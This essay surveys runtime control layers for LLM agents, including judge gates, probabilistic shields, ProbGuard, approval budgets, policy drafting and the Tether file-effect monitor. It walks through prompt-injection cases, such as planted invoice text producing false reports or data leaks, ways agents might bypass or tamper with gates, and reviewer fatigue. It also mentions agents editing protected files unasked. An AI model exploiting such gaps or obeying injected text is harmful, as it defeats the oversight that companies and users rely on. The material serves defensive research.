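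A judge's scores on fixed examples poorly predicted its effect on a running agent. Gemma-2-9B was one of the better judges of the 132 instructions. When it was used as a gate in the banking tasks, its strictest tested setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while the share of completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

### Why old logs can't settle how well a gate works

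A real block changes what the planner does next, so a gate can't be fully evaluated from the logs of an agent that ran without one. It is easy to count which actions in those logs the judge would have blocked, but the logs don't record how the planner would have responded.

Suppose two invoice assistants behave identically until something blocks them. When the gate refuses an e-mail with personal data, one assistant gives up and the other rewrites the e-mail and tries again. Their logs from runs without the gate are the same, and so are the judge's scores on those logs, but the second assistant's retry gives the judge another chance to miss personal data. Ray proves that no method limited to such logs and fixed scores can determine the trade-off between safety and blocked work for both assistants. To measure it, the company has to run its planner with the gate in place, preferably in a test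 environment.

Ray repeated the runs on three of AgentDojo's four environments to see which attacks the gates stopped. Of 389 task-attack pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the milder gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can push an agent onto a different harmful path. That is plausible, but some of these successes may be ordinary variation, because the number of successful attacks without any gate also went from 45 to 38 between his two rounds of runs.

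Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. Once the gate starts refusing e-mails, the planner's second attempts may look different from the violations in the calibration sample.

A gate can also use feedback by recording what it has blocked. In a small model Ray built, the planner gets one retry after a block. The retry is a violation 60% of the time if the first proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low score, although the retry looks the same in both cases. With the chance of a violation limited to 5%, the best gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step.

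### Shields for a world with risk

Even a perfect judge would not solve the delivery vehicle's problem, because the vehicle's actions have partly random outcomes. On an icy road, a shield that excludes every possible crash may have to block almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) therefore proposes a shield that permits some risk.

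It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and gives the probability of each next state after each action. For every action, software computes the chance of eventually reaching a bad state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. At 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield measures risk relative to the safest action because some situations have no good option, and it must always leave the system at least one action.

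Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots. In these tests, systems that learn by trial and error needed far fewer attempts with the shield. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

Suppose the vehicle has to cross ten junctions. A slow crossing carries a 1% risk of a crash and a fast one 2%. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows any crossing that is at most twice as risky as the slow one, so it allows a fast crossing every time. The total risk is about 9.6% for ten slow crossings and 18.3% for ten fast ones. If the company's limit is 12%, the vehicle can exceed it while following the shield's rule at every junction.

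In this example, the gate can solve the problem by keeping a running total of risk, as it does with payments. Under the 12% limit, it would allow two fast crossings and then require slow ones. But in general, even a shield with a perfect memory has to give something up. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. For the vehicle, it could look like this.

The vehicle goes to a northern or a southern depot with equal probability. Each depot has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to a crash. The company has set an unrealistically high limit, accepting a crash in up to half of all runs. A planner that takes the bad exit at only one depot, whether north or south, stays within the limit, but one that takes it at both crashes every time.

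When the planner proposes the bad exit at the northern depot, the shield has no way to check whether the planner would have done the same at the southern depot. If the shield allows the bad exit at both depots, the reckless planner always crashes. If it blocks the exit at either one, it obstructs a planner that was within the limit.

If a rule forbids a bad state entirely, a shield can enforce it without interfering with planners that already comply. Heck and colleagues show that for every limit on the probability of a bad state strictly between 0 and 100%, there is some environment in which no shield can do both. The reason is similar to Schneider's argument about information leaks. Whether a planner stays within the limit depends on what it would do in other runs, and the shield can observe only the current one.

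Shields can compromise in several ways. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the runs it can't observe. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the reported experiments it permitted only what a conventional shield would. An optimistic shield assumes the best and never obstructs a compliant planner, but it can't guarantee the limit. A third design fixes in advance which risks to permit. For example, it might allow the bad exit in the north but never in the south. It can add permissions based on logs of earlier runs, as long as the computed total risk stays within the limit. It must add them between runs, because changing the shield during a run can break the limit even if every version of the shield is safe.

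All these calculations depend on the probabilities in the model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a later method that scales better, but its strict guarantees also hold only when the probabilities relevant to safety are known.

### Learning the probabilities from an agent's own runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probabilities of a language-model agent's next actions from recorded runs, since they aren't known in advance. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

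An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. Software counts how often the robot moves from one state to another. In the example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" ended with the stove on, so the model gives that step a probability of about 17%. It also gives a small probability to possible moves that were never recorded.

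The result is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's prompt. It can therefore act before the robot has broken any rule.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to build each model:

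| Response when the predicted chance of staying safe is too low | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept the robot from doing most of its work. Warning the model instead let the robot do far more, but this version of ProbGuard doesn't enforce anything because it leaves the response to the model.

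ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead at the strictest threshold. But at that threshold it also raised an alarm in every scenario where nothing went wrong. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, the longest warning was 15.8 seconds and the shortest was a hundredth of a second. The monitor takes about a tenth of a second to run, so the shortest warning would have come too late to use.

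Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give a formula for how many recorded runs are needed for a reliable estimate. For the driving models, it would take between 185 and 1,016 runs to get within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence, even with the less demanding of two methods. The stronger guarantee used for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30, so the formula's guarantees don't cover any of the models behind these results, as the researchers acknowledge.

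The formula covers errors from limited data, but not errors from leaving something important out of the states, which more data would not fix. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen for one of two reasons. Five times out of six it goes to fetch a parcel, and 2% of those trips end badly. Otherwise it goes to help somebody upstairs, and 50% of those trips end badly. If the states don't record why it left, the model learns the average, 10%. It then predicts a 90% chance of staying safe in both situations, when the true chances are 98% and 50%. A million recordings would only make the 90% figure more precise.

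The recordings also show the robot operating without ProbGuard. The learned probabilities may no longer apply once warnings change the robot's behaviour, for the same reason that logs recorded without a gate can't be used to establish how well the gate works.

### Should the boundary itself be probabilistic?

Some designers would replace fixed rules with probabilistic ones throughout. Kayande, in *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents*, argues that controlling unpredictable agents with simple state machines leads to failures and unclear accountability. Kayande proposes giving the agent a goal and a "behavioral volume", a multidimensional boundary within which it can reason freely. Separate software measures how far the agent departs from its intended behaviour and how quickly it is drifting.

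The complaint is fair when the state machine prescribes the agent's steps, as a fixed workflow does. But rules can limit what an agent may do without prescribing its steps. The finance manager's rules already let the assistant replan freely within its scope, and they use no probabilities.

A score for overall behaviour can also hide a single harmful action. If the assistant makes 99 correct payments and one to a stranger, 99% of its payments are in scope. Measuring drift may reveal that a new model version behaves differently, which is useful, but it can't recover the money. When software can check a rule exactly, replacing that check with an estimate causes missed violations and has no benefit.

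The argument is stronger when the facts are uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that conventional shields classify every action as safe or unsafe even when noisy sensors make it unclear which is true. Its shield uses the sensor readings to shift the learner's action probabilities towards safer actions. If camera data give a 70% probability that the road ahead is clear, a conventional shield has to treat the road as either clear or blocked, while a probabilistic one can use the 70% estimate directly, although its output is only as reliable as that estimate.

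For the invoice assistant, the two approaches can be combined if the judge can only add restrictions. The gate first applies the supplier list and the limits, then blocks or escalates whatever the judge flags. A low score never overrides a fixed rule, so even a judge that misses everything can't cause a payment to a supplier not on the list or more than 5,000 euros of payments in a day. The judge can still block legitimate payments, and it can still miss violations of rules that only it can apply.

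The finance manager can shrink that last group by replacing some questions of meaning with stricter ones that software can answer. For instance, the gate could let the assistant send suppliers a standard payment notice without consulting the judge, as long as the executor fills in only the invoice number, amount and date from the company's records. The judge would then read only the e-mails the assistant writes in its own words.

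## What harm still gets through, and how much useful work is blocked?

A gate that works perfectly still enforces every mistake in its policy. If the finance manager mistypes a supplier's account number, the gate blocks every payment to that supplier. If she leaves a former supplier on the list, the gate lets through payments that the company doesn't owe. Testing the gate's code would find neither error, because the code does what the policy requires.

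Some harm gets through because nobody can write a rule against it that software can check. Suppose the assistant e-mails the director a weekly summary of unpaid bills. The gate can confirm that the e-mail goes to the director. But if an instruction hidden in an invoice leads the planner to write that nothing is overdue, the gate will let the false e-mail through because it is in scope.

### False reports through a permitted channel

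*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measures how much harm of this kind remains when a gate stops almost everything else. Its test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools for sending e-mail, changing configuration files and adjusting industrial equipment. In every attack episode, something the agent reads contains an injected instruction. A separate program then checks whether any action outside the user's request took effect.

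They compared four gates. The loosest checks only whether the task permits the tool. Two also check the arguments, one of them more carefully than the other. The strictest permits only the specific actions that the task needs and restricts where confidential data can go. Two real models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each ran 156 attack episodes per gate:

| Gate | Successful attacks, smaller model | Successful attacks, larger model |
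|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Permitted tools only | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Only actions the task needs | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest gate in place, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, so the low attack success rates are due to the gate.

The attacks that got through, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one, all came from a single task, in which the agent had to report on a pressure reading. The agent had permission to write the report, and it wrote a false one. The 156 episodes were spread over 13 tasks, or 12 per task, so the larger model apparently falsified the report every time. Its 7.7% rate therefore comes from one task in 13, and a company whose agent mostly writes reports could see a much higher rate with the same gate.

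The strictest gate's success on the other 12 tasks is partly a result of the test's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. Its permissions match the list that the checking program uses to decide what counts as unauthorised, and a real company has no such perfect list. The checking program also counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases.

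The results above come from runs with real models. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the model with a program that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in their collection. The strictest gate let at least one attack through in 23.1% of these episodes, always as a permitted action, such as a false report or an e-mail with a harmful link. The average harm was only 0.69 out of 10, but the score depends on which tool the agent uses, not on what the agent writes with it. Writing a file scores 3, whether the file contains a typo or a false assurance to a plant operator that a dangerous pressure is normal.

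### How well do people review an agent's actions?

Stricter argument checks can't detect a false report, so a company may want a person to read reports before they go out. This helps only if that person notices the errors.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful action that is hard to detect. An agent has to reconcile a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to send only the totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

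In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which were violations. Four groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
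| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the violations, and they were probably more alert than most reviewers, since half the requests they saw were violations. In a separate test, software that tracked which data had gone into which file detected 89.2% of violations.

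Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who approved or rejected each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

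Another group first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only 39.6%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call. Yan also recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Still, the result is a good reason for the finance manager to forbid payments above 2,000 euros rather than have the gate ask her about each one.

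### What happens after fifty prompts

Those experiments lasted less than half an hour, but someone who works with an agent all day may see hundreds of approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, described on the blog Hyrax, the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

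I would treat these figures with some caution because the account is second-hand and Anthropic was arguing for automatic review when it released its data. Fatigue also may not explain all of the decline, since people who approve everything may get through more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that people read carefully when a decision is large and infrequent.

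Many users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both).

A control layer shouldn't widen an agent's scope just because people keep approving its actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026), experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works reasonably well for code,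 which people can restore from an earlier version, but it is little use once a bank transfer has gone out.

### A budget for approval requests

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when a compromised planner keeps asking a tired reviewer. They assumed that the reviewer catches a violation with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

Here L is the average number of requests that ordinary work generates per task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the episode. With 0.57 ordinary requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of violations at first and about 36% after ten requests.

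These numbers don't come from an experiment, and they look optimistic. In this model, a fresh reviewer with no other work catches 90%, while the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 76% with the best display and 45% with the ordinary prompt.

Even so, without a gate, the compromised planner got at least one severe action past the simulated reviewer in every episode. It still succeeded in 92.6% of episodes when the simulation left out fatigue and the effect of repeated requests, because it could keep asking until the reviewer made one mistake.

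An approval budget limits this. After a fixed number of requests in an episode, the control layer denies all further ones automatically. Without a gate, the share of simulated episodes with a severe action was:

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% |
| No limit | 100% |

No severe action got through the strictest gate, with or without a reviewer. The reviewer helped by catching permitted actions with harmful content. When a person had to approve file writes and e-mails after the agent had read untrusted data, the share of episodes with a successful attack fell from 23.1% to 8.7%. This is a good use of a reviewer's limited attention, but how much it helps depends on the reviewer's assumed catch rate.

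The invoice assistant's control layer should limit requests per day, as it does with payments, rather than per episode. If each e-mail starts a new episode, an attacker who sends ten e-mails would get ten per-episode budgets. With a daily budget, an attacker could still use it up and hold back the plumber's genuine bill, but the finance manager can pay that bill herself.

### Checking a decision against the physical world

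Sometimes software can check content against a fact that the attacker doesn't control. Arunkumar and colleagues do this for maintenance agents. Their system rejects implausible predictions of a machine's remaining life and checks whether the agent's decision follows from the prediction. The second check is needed because an agent could report the prediction accurately and still order an urgent replacement because of instructions in a planted service bulletin.

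In one example, a machine has between 42.1 and 97.9 operating cycles left. A fixed rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the upper figure is below 25, and for no action only if the lower one is above 60. This machine meets neither condition, so the rule calls for an inspection and the system rejects the planner's urgent order. The planner gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

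With an open model as the planner, injected text changed the work order's urgency in 29% of attacks when the only defence was a careful prompt, and in none with the decision check. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the zero holds by construction. An attack succeeds only if the decision differs from the rule's, and the check rejects every such decision.

The decision check relies on the prediction being accurate, though. When an attacker altered the sensor readings, adding the decision check alone raised the attack success rate from 54% with the careful prompt to 88%. The planner had sometimes responded to a false alarm by ordering a harmless inspection, but the check forced it to follow the corrupted prediction. Adding the plausibility check as well reduced the rate to 12%.

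The plausibility check sent 2.7% of undisturbed readings to a person in the main test. At the paper's assumed cost of $45 per case, that adds about $1.20 per decision. The check compares each prediction with earlier ones it accepted, so an attacker who keeps every change small can gradually shift that history. In a test, this attack still caused false alarms for 63.8% of healthy readings, compared with 100% when the system checked only against a fixed range.

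Comparing each electricity bill with the previous few would have the same weakness. A supplier that adds 2% every month charges 27% more after a year, without sending a bill that looks unusual next to the previous few. Checking each bill against the contract price and the meter reading avoids this.

### Policies drafted by a language model

Somebody has to turn all these requirements into rules, and a large company may have hundreds of pages of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have language models do much of the work:

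1. Software uses the tool descriptions to list the actions and fields that rules can refer to.
2. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the company's written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services.
3. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. Another language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

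The drafting model revises the rules in response to any problems. Once the rules are final, the Cedar engine applies them deterministically, without a language model.

The software check confirms that the rules are well formed, but not that they are right. If the finance manager's limit of 2,000 euros becomes 20,000 in the draft, the draft still passes step 3. The model in step 4 should catch this, but it can make mistakes. If she forgot to write down the daily limit, comparing the draft with her text won't reveal the omission.

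A well-formed rule can also block nearly everything. Mondl and colleagues tested their method on simulated medical records, using a written policy of 88 rules. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of these rules by hand, and the generated policy covered more of them. The test replayed recorded runs through the generated policy, including a set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks that the hand-coded rules already protected. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of those runs, and the generated policy would have blocked it in 85.

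The high block rates could reflect broader coverage, as the paper presents them, but they could equally reflect a gate that makes the agent useless for updating records. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. If the recorded agents could do neither, the rules would block all their changes, while a live agent might be able to comply. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how much work an agent could complete under the policy. Based on field testing, they warn that developers may switch off protection entirely if a policy is too narrow.

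Language models can also make mistakes when they classify tools for a policy. Yan had a model read tool descriptions and decide which tools could take actions such as deleting something or spending money. Simulated bans on each kind of action missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

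Before using a drafted policy, the finance manager could run last year's correctly paid invoices through it. Every blocked invoice would mean that a rule is too strict or that the gate doesn't receive a fact it needs. She could also add payments that should be blocked, such as one for 2,001 euros, to find rules that are too loose.

### When a gate helps the agent finish its work

The designs that track untrusted data, such as CaMeL, complete fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and one of Ray's judge-based gates blocked 78% of all calls. But Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate can also raise task success in simulated airline customer service, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's rules forbid it.

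Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow it to cancel. The tool cancels the ticket anyway and reports success. The task has failed because the database is now wrong, but the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. Without gates, 78% of the observed failures were silent errors of this kind.

Reddy and colleagues added four gates. One checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip before it allows a cancellation. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else before doing any damage. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate on 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Repeating the test with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same average gain.

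The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Part of the gain may come from the gate's explanation rather than the block, because the researchers didn't test a gate that refuses without giving a reason. They also evaluated the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, and didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked just as well.

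Judged against the benchmark's correct solutions, all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of 42 by the baggage gate were wrong. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered task success.

In a retail version of the benchmark, the tools already rejected many forbidden requests. With gates added, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but much of it came from a programming error that blocked corrected requests. On one airline task, a gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent never found a permitted alternative.

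A better planner may gain less from a control layer. In Aljumaily and colleagues' runs without attacks, the smaller model made unauthorised changes in 40% of episodes, and the strictest gate raised its task completion from 50% to 71%. The larger model made none and completed 99% of its tasks with or without the gate. But the more recent GPT-5.2 also gained in the airline tasks, where its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that test.

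The invoice assistant's bank is more like the airline than the shop because it will pay the same invoice twice. A gate that checks invoice numbers therefore prevents duplicate payments that the assistant might never detect. If the bank already rejects account numbers with a wrong check digit, repeating that check in the gate adds little protection and creates another place for a bug.

### How often would general rules stop ordinary work?

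In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested rules that depend on earlier steps. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence. Five general rules each required earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

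The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. If one run in 100 were an attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules unsuitable for blocking and suggest using them to select runs for human review. But reviewing nearly 300 runs to find 7 attacks would soon cause the fatigue described above.

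The false alarms largely result from what the benchmarks record. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so no run contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs. A company can set up its own gate to request and record approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, 52.5% of runs contain the user's permission before a change.

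A more specific rule, which flags a payment only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data, did better even with these recordings. Compared with flagging all payments, it reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70%. The rule also depends on knowing where the account data came from. When it accepted any text that looked like an account entry, a planted line defeated it in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Accepting only replies to lookups the agent had actually made prevented this without adding false alarms.

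These are replays, so they don't show what an agent would do after a block. They also can't measure harm that lies in a message's wording. On another collection, where most unsafe runs involved problems such as bad advice or leaked private information, the general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe runs and 16.3% of safe ones.

The specific rule would still stop the first payment to every new supplier, just as the finance manager's list does. If the company takes on two suppliers a month, she would get two approval requests, few enough for her to call each supplier and confirm the account number.

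## What must be true of a deployment for the guarantee to hold?

Suppose the finance manager's rules are right and the gate applies them without error. The invoice assistant can still pay a stranger if somebody has left the bank password in a file it can read, because that payment never reaches the gate. The proofs for the gate all depend on how the company has installed it. Security engineers call everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold the trusted base. For a control layer, this comes down to five conditions:

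1. Every path from the agent to an effect passes through the gate.
2. The agent's tools and accounts permit no more than its scope.
3. The agent can't change the gate, its rules or the facts it relies on.
4. The gate reads each action as the system will execute it.
5. The running system has the configuration that its designers intended.

Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor always be invoked and be tamper-proof cover part of this list. Mistakes in the rules are a separate problem.

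### Paths around the gate

The company can look for paths around the gate by starting from the bank and listing everything that can move its money, such as the director's login, a saved card at an online shop and the accounting program's connection to the bank. It then checks whether the agent's computer holds any of these credentials or can reach a program that does. This is safer than starting from the agent and following each of its tools, because it also reveals paths that nobody built for the agent.

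A simple test is to switch off the gate in a copy of the system and have the assistant try to pay. If every path passes through the gate, every attempt fails. On the live system, someone can compare the bank statement with the gate's log each day. If a payment isn't in the log and no person made it, it bypassed the gate, but this check finds it only after the money has gone.

OpenAI uses both ideas for the models in its research systems, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a report in Russian. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must get permission from a central service called Control Room. If Control Room fails, no model covered by this rule can run until the service recovers. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the service.

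Stopping a model can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. A gate that stored the supplier list in this way could still pay a supplier half a minute after the finance manager removed them from it. Control Room also has a narrower job than a gate, because it determines only whether a model may run, not whether a particular action is in scope.

### Accounts that permit too much

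This condition is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. It matters most when one of the other four fails, because the assistant may then be able to do anything its bank login allows.

The company can limit the damage by giving the assistant a separate account with no overdraft and topping it up to 5,000 euros each morning. The assistant then can't spend more than 5,000 euros between top-ups, even with no gate. It could still pay a stranger, unless the bank lets the company restrict who receives payments from that account.

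To check this condition, someone compares each account's permissions with the actions the task needs and removes any permissions it doesn't need. They should also log in to a test environment without the gate, using the assistant's credentials, and try a few forbidden actions, such as opening the payroll.

### Protecting the gate's rules and records

An agent that can't switch off the gate may still be able to change something the gate depends on. The invoice gate depends on its own code, the policy, the supplier list, the day's total and a clock. The company has to find out who can change each of these, directly or indirectly. For example, an assistant that can't edit the supplier list itself could still add a supplier by editing a spreadsheet that another program uses to update the list every night.

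Coding agents are harder to separate from their gate because the gate's settings may be in the same folder as the project the agent has to edit. Running the gate on another machine, under an account the agent can't use, removes many of the ways the agent could change the gate. Someone can check for any that remain by trying to change each part of the gate from the agent's own account.

The logs need the same protection, since the company uses them to look for payments that bypassed the gate. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can later edit them, deliberately or by accident.

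### Working out what a command does

A payment request includes the account and amount, but a shell command, a line of text that tells a computer to run a program, may show almost nothing about its effects. For example, `python tidy.py` could sort a folder, or it could read the payroll and send it to a stranger. Reading the command isn't enough to determine which, and running it to find out could cause the harm.

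Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a system from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities that runs a command first and decides afterwards whether its effects become real:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes stay in the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact a server. A separate program, the proxy, holds back outgoing network requests.
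3. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. A policy engine checks the abstract actions against written rules.
5. If the engine allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

This also ensures that the file changes match what the engine approved, because Tether applies the same changes it checked. However, the proxy can't hold every network request until the command has finished, because a program may need a reply before it can continue. The proxy forwards or drops each request based on what the command has done so far, and it can't recall a request after forwarding it.

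In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there. Each file has a label, and only public files may leave:

| Step | What the command does | Report's label beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | Public | Allow |
| 3 | Uploads the report | Sensitive | Deny |

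The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a gate that checked only their text would treat them the same way. Tether distinguishes them because a copied file takes on the label of its source. This also works if the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files first.

Tether also keeps a label T for the agent, which is the highest label of anything the agent has read. From lowest to highest, the labels are public, internal, sensitive and secret. When the agent reads a file f with label σ(f), T becomes the higher of T and σ(f). Anything the agent then writes from memory gets a label of at least T. Copying one file to another doesn't raise T, because the contents never reach the agent.

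### Which parts of Tether are proved?

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, the proof checker that Agenra also uses. For the 24 rules in their experiments, they proved seven properties. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never reads any. Another is that secret data never goes to an outside server. The proofs cover every allowed sequence of abstract actions, of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them, because Lean checks every step.

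No proof covers the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether fails to detect a copy, the policy engine will apply its rules correctly to the wrong label and may allow the upload. To reduce this risk, Tether assumes that a program that reads one file and then writes another has copied the first into the second, even if their contents are unrelated.

To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations with known labels, carried them out by many different methods, and checked whether Tether reached the same labels and verdicts. They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps. That is good evidence that those gaps are closed, but weak evidence that there are no others.

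Tether's trusted base also includes the core of the operating system, the tracing program, the proxy and Lean itself. The paper excludes attacks that break out of the isolated environment.

### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Every task had the same rules, with labels and lists of permitted files and servers adapted to its description. They compared Tether with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy written into its instructions:

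| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Ordinary runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Giving the classifier the exact policy reduced false blocks but made it miss slightly more attacks. The classifier applied the list of permitted servers inconsistently and missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Tether's 74 false blocks include 50 runs in which the agent edited a protected file without being asked to and 7 in which it contacted a server not declared for the task. A company might well want to block these actions. The other 17 involved commands such as a search of the whole disk, which also opens secret files.

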